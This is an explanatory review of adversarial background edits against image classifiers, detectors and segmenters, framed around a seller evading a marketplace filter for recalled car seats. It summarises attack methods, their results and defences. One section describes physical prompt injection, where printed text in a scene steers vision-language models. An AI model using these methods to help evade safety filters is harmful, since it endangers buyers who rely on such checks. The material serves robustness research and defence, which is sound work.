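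One study tested normally trained models on objects pasted onto backgrounds from either another photo of the same class or a photo of a random class. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy is mostly due to what the background shows. For models trained on the full ImageNet, accuracy was 6–14 percentage points lower with random-class backgrounds. ResNet-50, for example, scored 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random-class ones.

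An attacker who can choose the background does much better than this average suggests. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the model predict the background's class instead of the object's. A single background, taken from a photo of an insect, made a model classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. Neither result required computing gradients or adding noise. Reaching 87.5% requires trying a large collection of backgrounds on each object, which is impractical for an attacker who has to create a listing for every attempt. The insect background takes only one attempt per object once the attacker has found it, but the 52% comes from a ResNet-50 trained on just the nine classes, and models trained that way relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ImageNet models did.

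For about 35% of the photos, a model was right about the original but wrong about the same object on a random background. More accurate models tended to do better with changed backgrounds, so the problem might fade as models improve.

Image classifiers are still sensitive to the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including several versions of the vision transformer and CLIP. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photos, filled the holes and pasted in other objects. To measure how well an object fits a scene, they compared its class with that of the original object, counting two classes as close if ten trained classifiers assign them similar weights. Accuracy fell for every model between the closest pairs and the most distant, by 9–19 percentage points.

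With the object removed, six representative models still chose its exact class from the background alone 13.3% of the time on average, out of 1,000 possible classes.

For a minority of backgrounds, however, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the scene. These were more often human environments than natural ones. The seller's living room may be such a background, in which case an odd setting might make the seat easier to recognise. The accuracy curves also had a different shape when Bersch and colleagues based distance on the meanings of class names, so a setting that seems odd to a person isn't necessarily the one that confuses a classifier most.

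A background can mislead a model without erasing the evidence for the object. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, divides a photo into small squares and combines information from all of them into one answer. In some of the photos it misread, many squares still contained evidence for the correct object, but the combined answer was wrong. A correction that drew on this evidence raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the photos analysed.

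In a selected example from *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), a classifier labelled a jay as a sea lion after the researchers placed the bird on a beach. Experiments of this kind swap one natural-looking background for another, and most choose the new background at random or by rank. They show that the background affects the classifier's answer, but they do not measure how well an optimised background edit would work.

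Training can reduce a model's dependence on the background. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such photos rose by 17.3 points, though it did somewhat worse on ordinary ones. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) automates the process with one model that finds the object and another that fills in the background behind it. The paper recommends this over classifying only the cut-out object, which would require a reliable cut-out for every new photo.

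### Small changes around nine objects

Rothberg and colleagues say their attack is, to their knowledge, the first to make only limited changes and only to background pixels. Their main test used nine photos of 300 by 300 pixels and white-box access to Inception v3. On average, the attack changed 49% of the pixels. The classifier's mean confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002, and the correct class wasn't among its ten most likely answers for any of the edited photos. The table shows five of the nine.

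| Photo | Pixels changed | Confidence in correct class before | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triceratops | 35.6% | 0.98 | Coral reef |
| Hammer | 15.5% | 0.93 | Hand blower |
| Tarantula | 61.0% | 0.96 | Wolf spider |
| Hen | 36.3% | 0.38 | Potter's wheel |
| Kite | 76.0% | 0.001 | Brain coral |

The kite shouldn't count as a success, because the classifier had already misclassified it as an umbrella before the attack. The other eight photos had a mean confidence of 0.80 before the attack, and the attack worked on all of them. Eight photos is a very small sample. If the true success rate were only 69%, eight successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. This calculation assumes the photos were selected at random, which the paper doesn't claim.

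The results show that an attacker sometimes needs very little background. In the hammer photo, changing the 15.5% of the image outside the object's box was enough. But the paper gives no ε for this test, so its statement that the edited photos look almost identical to the originals is not quantified. It also does not compare the edits with random noise. Some errors are more useful than others, since calling a tarantula a wolf spider is a much smaller mistake than calling a triceratops a coral reef.

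Rothberg and colleagues also ran larger tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The background attack lowered accuracy from 99.19% to 0.08% on MNIST and from 95.17% to 59.26% on CIFAR-10. It used a crude mask that left the middle pixels alone and edited the rest, without locating the object. In a CIFAR-10 photo, a horse's legs or a plane's wings can easily reach the border, so some of these edits probably changed the object itself.

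In these tests, each editable pixel could change by up to 0.3, which is normal for MNIST but almost ten times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Changes that large would be hard to miss in a tiny colour photo. The starting accuracy of 95.17% is also surprisingly high for the small networks the paper describes, which have two convolutional layers, so the accuracy figures may come from a different model.

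The paper's loss figures, where a higher loss means a stronger attack, allow a direct check of the subset argument. Rothberg and colleagues trained three models per dataset and attacked each one with edits to the whole image and with edits to the background only.

| Dataset and training | Whole-image attack | Background-only attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unedited images | 54.00 | 2.96 |
| CIFAR-10, whole-image attacks | 2.34 | 0.52 |
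| CIFAR-10, background-only attacks | 45.37 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, unedited images | 68.19 | 61.80 |
| MNIST, whole-image attacks | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| MNIST, background-only attacks | 0.55 | 0.23 |

The whole-image attack was stronger in all six cases, as expected. On the ordinary MNIST model, editing only the area around the digit was nearly as effective as editing the whole image, but the gap was much larger on CIFAR-10.

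Training on background edits protected the CIFAR-10 model against background edits but hardly at all against whole-image edits, where the loss was still 45.37. It also slightly improved performance on unedited photos. Training on whole-image edits protected against both attacks but nearly doubled the loss on unedited photos, from about 0.21 to 0.40. A marketplace that trained its filter only against background edits would have to be confident that sellers wouldn't edit the seat itself.

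### Visible noise on two per cent of the photo

Karmon and colleagues allowed a visible edit in any colours but confined it to a square of 42 by 42 pixels in a photo of 299 by 299, or about 2% of the area. They attacked Inception v3 with white-box access. They placed the square near a corner, where it was least likely to cover the main object, instead of using a mask to locate that object.

The first test used a separately computed square for each combination of photo, position and randomly chosen wrong class. The classifier chose this target class in 91% of cases, and in 79% it did so with at least 90% confidence. In 98% it no longer gave the original answer. The paper gives the number of cases as 100 in one place and 110 in another, so the percentages are slightly uncertain. Moving a square by a single pixel was enough to bring back the original answer.

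To make the squares less fragile, Karmon and colleagues optimised each one on 100 photos at random positions. They made 20 squares, one per target class, and placed each in the bottom right corner of 100 new photos. The classifier output the target class 89% of the time and never its original class. An attacker with the weights could therefore compute one square and reuse it on any number of photos. The squares also worked at most positions when the researchers moved them across the whole photo, but some of those positions covered the object, so that result isn't limited to background edits.

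The toy classifier would resist this attack. Two per cent of its values is about 3,011, and changing all of them from black to white, or the reverse, would lower the score by at most 3.01, leaving it at about +1. The toy classifier gives every value the same small weight, so an attacker has to change a large area. Inception v3 evidently works differently, since a small area of extreme values can outweigh the rest of the photo.

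An error caused by a background edit may be difficult to trace to its cause. Karmon and colleagues took a photo of a sports car that a classifier labelled an iPod with 98% confidence because of a square of noise in the background. They then computed which pixels would have to change to restore the correct label. Most were on the front of the car and its surroundings, and hardly any were in the square. A marketplace that used this kind of map to investigate a misread photo could examine the wrong part of it. A person looking at the photo would notice the square at once, but might not recognise it as an attack.

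### Object detectors

An object detector finds and labels each object in a photo and draws a box around it. The marketplace might prefer a detector to a classifier because it could find a recalled seat in a cluttered room. However, detectors also use pixels outside the box, so the background can still affect their results.

The receptive field of a network's output is the area of the photo that can affect it. In a convolutional network, each layer computes a value from a small neighbourhood in the layer below, often three by three positions. Two such layers cover five by five pixels and ten cover 21 by 21, and the area grows faster when the network shrinks the image between layers. In a deep detector, the receptive field often extends well beyond the object. This helps the detector use context, but it also lets an attacker affect the result by editing the background.

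In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2019) tested background edits on 13 detectors and 2,000 photos from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. With white-box access, they placed a few faint patches in the background. The gap between the patches and the objects was at least a fifth of the longest side of the largest object's box. The patches then grew in whichever direction the gradient was strongest. The attack aimed to lower the scores of real objects, shift their boxes and create false objects in the background.

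The changes were limited by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE), where MSE is the mean squared change in colour steps. The minimum PSNRs of 35 and 30 decibels allow typical changes within the patches of about 4.5 and 8 steps, so the budgets were similar in size to 8/255.

The table gives the mean average precision of four of the detectors. This score, out of 100, rises when a detector finds more of the real objects and falls when it reports objects that aren't there.

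| Detector | Unedited | Random noise in patches | Attack on real objects' scores only | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 38.3 | 36.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 50.7 | 41.9 |
| SSD, VGG16 | 48.3 | 47.8 | 36.9 | 24.5 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 49.0 | 49.6 | 40.0 | 33.3 |

The random-noise column is a useful control that Rothberg and colleagues lacked. Random noise of the same size in the same places had almost no effect, so the damage came from the pattern of the changes.

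The fourth column is more informative for the seller than the last. Part of the full attack's effect comes from false objects, but a filter that still detects the seat will reject the listing even if it also detects a non-existent television. The attack on real objects' scores caused less than half of the full attack's damage against SSD, but nearly all of it against the ResNet-152 version of Faster R-CNN.

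The patches transferred poorly between detectors. Those made for the ResNet-152 detector lowered the score of the VGG16 version only from 62.4 to 61.9. Patches transferred better between two versions of YOLO with the same underlying network, lowering the score from 46.6 to 39.9. Someone without access to the marketplace's detector would gain little from patches made on a different one.

*Attack Anything* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker much more freedom. It replaced everything outside the objects with a single conspicuous pattern, optimised on many photos at once so that it would work behind objects it had never appeared with. The only limits on the pattern's colours were the valid range and a preference for smooth transitions.

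On COCO, the white-box pattern lowered the score of the detector YOLOv5x from 68.9 to 26.1, which the paper reports as a drop of 62.1%. Part of that drop came from removing the objects' normal surroundings, since replacing the background with random noise lowered the score to 59.3. Patterns made for 18 other detectors lowered it to between 47.9 and 56.5. An attacker with the weights could therefore lower the score about 33 points further than random noise did, and one with only a substitute detector could lower it between 3 and 11 points further.

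The attack often failed when an object stood among other objects, such as a phone in front of people or passengers inside a bus. Lian and colleagues left all the objects intact, so much of what surrounded each object in these scenes stayed the same. A car seat photographed alone against a wall leaves this kind of attack more background to change than one photographed in a crowded garage. Lian and colleagues also report success with a physical version, which displayed the pattern on a screen behind a bottle of cola.

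These direct tests mostly used detectors and classifiers that are now several years old. The closest recent experiment is *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025), which attacked more modern detectors, including YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, without access to their weights. For each object, it searched for a minimal set of pixels that would produce the same detection with the rest of the photo masked out. In about 62% of cases, part of this set lay outside the object's bounding box.

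They then made one simple change to the pixels in this set, such as blurring them, adding noise or shifting them slightly. On YOLOv11, the detection disappeared in 7.8% of cases when they changed pixels inside the box, but in only 3.3% when they changed pixels outside it. The successful edits outside the box were smaller, averaging about 950 pixels compared with 3,000 for those inside. On RT-DETR, both rates were close to zero (0.10% inside and 0.07% outside).

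These low rates are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do, because each edit was a single attempt without optimisation. The paper's stronger attack made more than 30% of YOLOv11 detections disappear at a small LPIPS distance, but it could also edit pixels inside the box, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of background edits. A box is also only an estimate of where the object ends. The experiment confirms that recent detectors use pixels outside the box and that changing those pixels can occasionally remove a detection. It doesn't show how well these detectors would withstand a white-box attack confined to the background.

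### Legible text in the scene

Vision-language models can read text in a photo, which exposes them to an attack that mostly doesn't affect classifiers with a fixed list of categories. They are trained to connect pictures with words, including words that appear inside the picture, so a sign, a label or a sheet of paper in the background can change the model's output about the subject. The text may make a false claim about the scene or give an instruction, which the model can process as part of its task.

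This kind of edit hardly fits the standard formula. It may cover only a small part of the photo, but it is fully visible and changes the colours there by a large amount. It affects the model through its meaning, so the attacker needs neither gradients nor a perturbation budget. People can read it too, and it will often look like an ordinary part of the scene.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, placed printed text on objects in simulated and real environments. Their attacker knows little more than the name of the system, can't query it and doesn't know what its user will ask. They report success rates of up to 98% across ten models. The tasks were planning, navigation and answering questions about a scene, so these rates can't be applied to a product filter, which may use one fixed question carefully worded by its operator.

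If the marketplace's filter is a classifier that outputs only "recalled seat" or "anything else", it has no instructions for text in the photo to override. A sign could still affect its score, as any other background object could. If the marketplace uses a vision-language model to check whether the photo shows a recalled product, text in the scene becomes a serious concern. Instructing the model to ignore all text would be a poor fix, because the model number on the packaging may be the only visible difference between a recalled seat and a safe one.

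## Larger budgets for the background than for the subject

A background-only attack changes no pixels of the subject. In *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) relax this rule with the dual-perturbation attack, which makes small changes to the subject and much larger ones to the background.

Tong and colleagues start from the premise that an attacker's edit only needs to be unsuspicious, meaning that viewers may see it but have no reason to think it is an attack. They assume that visible noise arouses less suspicion in the background, because people pay less attention to that part of a picture. In their example, a photo of bears, noise of up to 40/255 around the bears leaves them recognisable, while the same amount on the bears makes the picture ambiguous.

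### Two budgets and a salience term

The attack solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) + λ · S(x + δ) over all δ with ‖(1 − m) ⊙ δ‖ₚ ≤ ε₁ and ‖m ⊙ δ‖ₚ ≤ ε₂

As before, the mask m is 1 in the background and 0 on the subject, so ε₁ is the subject's budget and ε₂ is the background's. If the two budgets are equal and λ is zero, the attack is the same as the ordinary whole-image attack in the ℓ∞ norm. It is not the same in the ℓ2 norm, where two separate budgets of 2 allow a total of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8.

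The second term keeps the background from attracting attention. DeepGaze II, a neural network that predicts where people will look, distributes a total of 1 over the photo's pixels, and S is the share that falls on the subject. If noise on the wall moved a tenth of the predicted gaze from the car seat to the wall, S would fall by 0.1. The number λ sets the weight of this term. A λ of 1 is fairly mild pressure because S can't fall by more than 1, so the attacker would still accept a very conspicuous wall if it raised the loss by 2.

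Tong and colleagues adapt PGD as follows.

1. Draw a random perturbation for each region within that region's budget, and combine the two.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and the salience term together, using the whole edited photo.
3. Split the perturbation and the gradient into a subject part and a background part.
4. Update each part with its own step size, then pull it back into its own budget.
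5. Merge the two parts and return to step 2.

The split is needed because the two limits together don't form the simple shape that PGD normally clips to. No pixel belongs to both regions, so clipping each region separately is equivalent to clipping them jointly. Suppose the subject has an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255, the background has a budget of 20/255 and a step size of 5/255, and both gradients stay positive. Without the random start, a red value of 90 on the seat's cover reaches its limit of 94 after four steps, and a value of 200 on the wall reaches its limit of 220 in the same number of steps.

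With these budgets, and half of the photo as background, the attack can lower the toy classifier's score by

75,264 × 0.001 × 4/255 + 75,264 × 0.001 × 20/255 ≈ 1.18 + 5.90 = 7.08

The score falls from +4 to about −3.08, and the background changes alone would have been enough to make it negative. A uniform budget of 12/255, the average of 4/255 and 20/255, would lower the score by the same amount. With equal weights everywhere, the attacker benefits from the larger total budget, not from its location.

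### Trained at 2, attacked at 20

The main experiment used ImageNet-10, a set of photos from ten classes such as bus, bear and bicycle. Tong and colleagues compared three versions of ResNet-34. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training with PGD and an ℓ2 budget of 2 for the whole photo, and one trained on dual perturbations, with a budget of 2 on the subject and 20 on the background. Spread evenly over half of a 224 × 224 photo, a norm of 2 changes each colour value by just under 2 steps, and a norm of 20 changes it by about 19.

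A white-box attack with budgets of 2 and 20 reduced the PGD-trained model's robust accuracy below 10%. Tong and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 40%" for the model trained on dual perturbations. They presumably mean percentage points, since a relative gain of 40% would leave accuracy below 14%. The paper plots the results and gives only these rounded limits in the text.

The total norm of such an edit can reach √(2² + 20²), or about 20.1, which is ten times the budget used to train the second model. Tong and colleagues go too far in concluding that their attack defeats all state-of-the-art defences, because these edits exceed the PGD-trained model's budget, and that model did withstand ordinary ℓ2 PGD attacks. The experiment does show how little a claim of robustness up to a norm of 2 covers, which matters if attackers care less about changes to the background.

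The comparison also favours the third model, which trained on the same budgets used in the test, though without the salience term. A model trained with PGD at a larger whole-image budget would have helped to show whether the gain came from the location of the changes or just from their size. Size probably accounts for some of it, because under ordinary PGD, which doesn't favour the background, the third model was up to 20 points more accurate than the second at norms above 3.

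Training with two budgets can still make sense. Training against a norm of 20.1 everywhere would also cover the dual perturbations, but larger training budgets tend to reduce accuracy on unedited photos. With two budgets, a defender can use the larger one only where they expect large changes.

ImageNet-10 has only 100 test photos, so if a model gets 10 of them right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. A 40-point gap is far too large to be chance, but a 5-point gap, which is only five photos, could be.

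The tests on other datasets used different budgets.

| Dataset | Width in pixels | Test images | ℓ2 budgets, subject and background | ℓ∞ budgets, subject and background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 224 | 100 | 2 and 20 | 4/255 and 20/255 |
| STL-10 | 96 | 100 | 1 and 5 | 4/255 and 20/255 |
| Segment-6 | 32 | 1,200 | 0.5 and 2.5 | 8/255 and 40/255 |

Tong and colleagues also attacked randomised smoothing, which classifies a photo by a vote over many noisy copies of it. With 100 copies, it classified 71.4% of unedited Segment-6 images correctly. Accuracy fell to 9.6% with ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 for the subject and 20/255 for the background, and to 0.4% when both budgets were doubled. Quadrupling the noise raised accuracy under the smaller budgets to 15.6%, but lowered accuracy on unedited images to 47.7%.

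Dual perturbations also transferred better to other models than PGD edits did, by up to 40% on ImageNet-10. A larger budget alone would improve transfer. For the toy classifier, a substitute has to match the signs of 92% of the target's weights at a uniform 8/255, but only 78% when the budgets are 4/255 and 20/255. This matters to the seller, who would have to rely on substitutes.

### Predicted gaze as a measure of suspicion

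The subject's share of predicted gaze stayed above 0.5 in nearly all cases and above 0.9 in most. Raising λ increased this share, and moderate values didn't noticeably weaken the attack. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that the edited backgrounds still didn't look suspicious.

However, Tong and colleagues tested no human viewers. On ImageNet-10 and STL-10, they used DeepGaze II to define the mask, guide the attack through S, and score the result. The "foreground" was every pixel whose predicted gaze exceeded the midpoint between the photo's lowest and highest values. Some of the high scores therefore follow from how the mask was defined. Because the attack raises S by following DeepGaze II's gradient, it may also fool that network without changing where people look. On Segment-6, they dropped the salience term because the images are too small for DeepGaze II.

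Even a perfect prediction of where people look wouldn't measure whether they become suspicious. A buyer may look at a bright poster behind the seat and think nothing of it, while a member of staff investigating a complaint may barely glance at a wall and still notice the coloured speckles all over it. A mask based on gaze also may not match the object being sold. If a bright toy stands next to the seat, the mask may count the toy as foreground and part of the seat as background.

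The background isn't always a good place to hide noise. *VIP* (2025), which studies edits that hide parts of a photo from vision-language models, reports that the visibility of changes depends heavily on texture and is highest in flat, uniform areas. In a photo of a car seat with patterned fabric in front of a plain white wall, the same noise would be easier to see on the wall than on the seat, contrary to the assumption behind the two budgets.

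A change of 20/255 is also large compared with what people can detect when they look for it. In the survey for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 330 people who had just seen examples of the noise recognised whole-image edits to bird photos more than half the time at 4/255 and over 80% of the time at 8/255.

### A second object in the background

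Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, asked people directly about the photo's subject. Their attack has no fixed budget per pixel. It uses an image generator to add a second object, the "carrier", to the background, then steers the whole picture towards a chosen wrong class.

The carrier protects the subject because the attack scales every update to a fixed overall size. If the gradient has a norm of 3 on the subject and 4 on everything else, the overall norm is 5, and the subject's part of the update is 3/5 of the full size. Adding a carrier with a gradient norm of 12 raises the overall norm to 13 and shrinks the subject's part to 3/13. This calculation assumes that the other gradients stay fixed, which wouldn't be exactly true in a real photo.

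Jiang and colleagues tested 20 subjects, such as particular dogs, toys and shoes, with 30 target classes each. With strong guidance, the attack fooled a white-box ResNet-50 every time, with or without a carrier. They used another vision network to measure how similar the attacked subject was to the clean version, with 1 meaning no measured difference. The similarity was 0.79 without a carrier and 0.93 or 0.98 with one, depending on how they built the carrier.

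Three annotators then looked at each of 5,400 attacked images and chose the main subject from four labels. The majority picked the intended subject in all but two images. This is good evidence that the carrier remained less prominent than the subject, but it doesn't show whether the images looked tampered with.

The attack transferred best when the carrier belonged to the target class. The target then appeared among other classifiers' top five answers 34–55% of the time, compared with 2% without a carrier. Many of these answers are hardly errors, since a classifier that lists "padlock" for a photo of a dog next to a padlock is naming an object in the photo. The marketplace has a stricter task, because it must decide whether a photo shows the recalled seat, which is still there when a pram is next to it.

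### How attacks divide their changes

Unlike the toy classifier, real models often respond more to changes on the subject. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work that found edits to the object more effective than edits to the background. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that an attack is less effective when it uses its budget on regions that receive little of the model's attention. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) describes an attack that keeps the total budget fixed and adds a reward for moving changes to places where the model's gradient is above average. An attacker with a fixed total budget may therefore prefer to edit the subject, so a larger budget for the background can partly compensate for the weaker effect of edits there.

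A perceptual budget can shift changes towards the background without anyone specifying a mask. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (Azizmalayeri and Rohban, 2021) compared attacks that keep the LPIPS distance small with attacks that keep the ℓ2 norm small. It used a segmentation network to estimate which pixels belonged to the subject, then divided the average change per subject pixel by the average change per background pixel.

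| Dataset | ℓ2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 1.42 |
| ImageNet-100 | 1.16 | 1.06 |

A value of 1 would mean equal change per pixel in both regions. The LPIPS attack was closer to 1 on both datasets, but it still changed subject pixels more than background ones. Azizmalayeri and Rohban attribute the shift toward the background to the network inside LPIPS, whose activations respond mainly to the object, so background changes add less to the distance. The extra allowance for the background therefore reflects what a network responds to, and a buyer might judge those changes differently.

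They consider this bias a flaw in a training method and use an ℓ2 penalty instead. On CIFAR-10, their model averaged 55.4% accuracy against attacks not used in training, compared with 49.4% for a model trained with LPIPS. The two methods also differed in other ways, such as the number of steps.

Researchers have divided the training budget between the regions in opposite ways. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* sets the budget to zero on important pixels so that the model can still learn fine details there. A 2024 method called PART instead reduces the budget on unimportant pixels. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on photos of 200 bird species. The training budget was 8/255, and AutoAttack could edit the whole photo at test time. The zero-budget method protected the area inside a human-drawn outline of the bird.

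| Training | Unedited | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 34.6% | 22.2% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| PART, less budget on unimportant pixels | 46.7% | 30.1% | 17.5% | 4.2% |
| Zero budget on the bird | 52.3% | 33.7% | 19.6% | 5.0% |
| Friendly adversarial training, no mask | 53.2% | 35.3% | 20.9% | 5.6% |

Training only on edits around the bird beat ordinary adversarial training even when the attacker could edit the bird. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Rothberg and colleagues, by contrast, background training gave little protection against whole-image edits. The last method, which uses the mildest edits that still cause an error regardless of where they fall, did slightly better than both mask-based methods. Gentler training may therefore account for more of the benefit than the location of the edits does.

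### Removing the background

The obvious defence against large background changes is to black out the background before the photo reaches the classifier. With a perfect mask, this would stop every background-only attack and reduce a dual-perturbation attack to its small changes on the subject, which lower the toy classifier's score by only 1.18.

Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* after noticing that a simple defence for handwritten digits also cleaned up the background. The defence turns every pixel fully black or fully white, which makes MNIST classifiers much more robust but fails on colour photos. The researchers suspected that it works on digits mainly because it removes the noise around them.

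One VGG-19 classifier was trained on complete images and another on images with the background blacked out. The two datasets were everyday objects from COCO, cropped and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and German traffic signs. The attack was ten steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and training | Unedited, complete | Unedited, subject only | Attacked, complete | Attacked, subject only |
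|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, ordinary | 79.46% | 81.64% | 2.28% | 3.01% |
| COCO, adversarial | 61.51% | 72.92% | 30.80% | 53.62% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 98.04% | 98.04% | 18.69% | 38.38% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial | 89.54% | 91.20% | 55.25% | 64.57% |

After adversarial training, removing the background raised robust accuracy by 22.8 points on COCO and 9.3 points on the traffic signs. The paper's conclusion lists these gains as 21.8 and 1.7 points, which doesn't match its table. Without adversarial training, removing the background barely helped on COCO, because an attacker who can change the object at 8/255 doesn't need to change the background.

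Some of the gain may come from leaving the attacker fewer values to change, whichever part of the photo is blacked out. Vaishnavi and colleagues cite theoretical work in which vulnerability grows with the number of inputs. Blacking out random patches with the same total area as the background would have been a useful control.

Borji (2020), in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran a similar test on MNIST and on small pictures of clothing. He placed the objects on white noise and compared classifiers with and without background subtraction. Subtraction made the classifiers much more robust, and one that used only the outline of the remaining digit was almost perfect on MNIST. He attacked them only with the single-step fast gradient sign method, which is a weak test.

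Vaishnavi et al. and Borji both assume that the mask is correct and allow the attacker to edit only the subject, so they describe their results as an upper bound on what the defence could achieve. In a real system, the marketplace would have to compute the mask from the photo the seller uploaded.

More recently, Jiang and colleagues tested how removing part of the background affects finished attacks. They took 1,130 images that a classifier had assigned to the attacker's target class and painted the carrier white, leaving the subject as it was. In 597 cases (52.8%), the classifier no longer chose the target, though it didn't necessarily choose the correct class instead. It still chose the target in the other 47%, as one might expect, since the attack had also altered the subject and the rest of the scene.

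### The segmenter as a target

A segmenter is a model that assigns each pixel to an object or to the background. It is usually a neural network, so an attacker can fool it too. Tong and colleagues make this objection to Vaishnavi's defence and to a related defence that blurs the background.

Two kinds of segmentation error could help the seller. The segmenter might label part of an edited wall as part of the seat, which would let the wall's noise reach the classifier. It might also label the seat as background and black it out. The classifier would then correctly detect no recalled seat in the masked photo, and the listing would go live. The marketplace could guard against the second error by having a person review photos with no detectable subject, but some honest sellers' photos would also be sent for review.

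*SegTrans* (2025) shows that attacks on segmenters can work without access to their weights. It computes edits on substitute models and measures the damage by mean intersection over union. For each class, this score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the area covered by either. On a standard set of everyday photos, the score under attack stayed below 40% even for segmenters with adversarial training. Adding random noise to the edited images hardly changed the score.

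The edge of the mask is likely to fail first. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) finds that pixels near object boundaries or in complex textures are the easiest to disturb, while pixels that the segmenter classifies with full confidence hardly change. A seat against a plain wall should therefore be harder to mis-segment than one in a cluttered garage. A slightly ragged outline may do little harm, though, since the classifier still receives most of the seat. Both of these attacks target the segmenter's own output, so their success rates don't measure how often the segmenter and classifier together would accept the seller's photo.

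Vaishnavi and colleagues see some hope in statistical tests that can detect attacks on segmenters. Tong and colleagues instead use a training method that needs masks only for the training photos. The finished classifier reads each upload whole, so there is no segmenter for the seller to fool. The classifier's protection still depends on the budgets chosen for training. Changing the wall's pixel values by 0.3, as in the earlier repainting example, is a shift of about 76 colour steps, nearly four times the 20 steps (20/255) that Tong and colleagues allow.

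## What a real submitter can change

A defender who trains a classifier with two perturbation budgets still has to guess how much the seller will change the photo. Gilmer and colleagues instead describe five kinds of change that an attacker might be free to make, none of which involves a norm.

### Five kinds of permitted change

The kinds differ in who chooses the starting image and in what a person must still see in the result.

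| Kind of change | Who chooses the starting image | What a person must still see |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Someone else | No difference from the starting image |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Someone else | The same content, such as the same person |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | Something that looks like a real input |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker | The right sort of content, such as any cat |
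| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Nothing in particular |

"Indistinguishable" is a stricter condition than looking normal, because the edited image must look the same as the one the attacker started from. If the wall in the seller's photo changed from white to cream, the photo would still look normal, but anyone with both versions could tell them apart. The condition therefore matters only when somebody can compare the two. Gilmer and colleagues also allow for a weaker version, in which the attacker benefits when fewer viewers notice the difference but doesn't depend on it.

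A content-preserving perturbation can be as obvious as the attacker likes. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can visibly alter the video, but it still has to show that match.

A non-suspicious input is close to what Tong and colleagues call unsuspicious. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people banned from a building. Cameras compare visitors with a list of banned faces, while guards, who don't know the faces, watch for odd behaviour. Any member may try to get in, wearing any disguise that leaves the face mostly uncovered and looks like a real person, and nobody at the door compares the disguise with their undisguised face.

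A content-constrained input may look very suspicious. Spammers build images from scratch to get advertisements past filters, and it doesn't matter if the reader recognises the result as spam. With malware, human perception may not matter at all, since the program only has to work. An unconstrained attacker doesn't even have to preserve particular content. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can hold anything they like in front of the camera.

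### The seller, the claimant and the rival

The seller's photo of the recalled car seat is a content-constrained input, meaning the seller can take any photo that lets buyers see the seat. The seller can photograph it from behind, outdoors, at dusk, or next to a pram, and nobody who sees the listing will know what the other photos looked like. Staff may open the listing after a complaint, which gives the seller some reason to avoid an obviously doctored picture. The reason is weak, because staff will see a recalled seat whether or not the background looks strange.

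In a second invented case, a driver with a scratched car door makes an insurance claim. A model estimates the repair cost from the driver's photo, and an adjuster looks at the photo before the insurer pays. The driver wants the model to classify the scratch as damage that requires a new door. Because the driver takes the photo, the adjuster has no original to compare it with. The photo only has to look like a genuine picture of a damaged car, which makes it a non-suspicious input. Coloured speckles across the bonnet would probably make the adjuster suspicious, but a change in the light would not.

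Even an invisible edit might not help the driver. If it fools only the model, the adjuster sees a scratch beside an estimate for a new door and may well question the amount. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about an attacker who alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger sum. A bank teller who compares the image with the transaction will reverse the transaction, so an ordinary forgery may work better. Likewise, the driver has more to gain from a photo in which the damage looks worse to a person, because that would mislead both the model and the adjuster. An edit that misleads only the model is useful if the adjuster checks that the photo looks genuine but leaves the estimate to the software.

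In a third invented case, an honest seller lists a legal car seat, and a rival wants the marketplace to reject it as a recalled one. The rival has gained control of an online tool that the seller uses to resize photos, and can alter each photo that passes through it. The seller, not the rival, chooses the photo, keeps the original on a phone and will probably look at the listing's preview. If the seat in the preview has a strange pattern, the seller will stop using the tool and upload the original.

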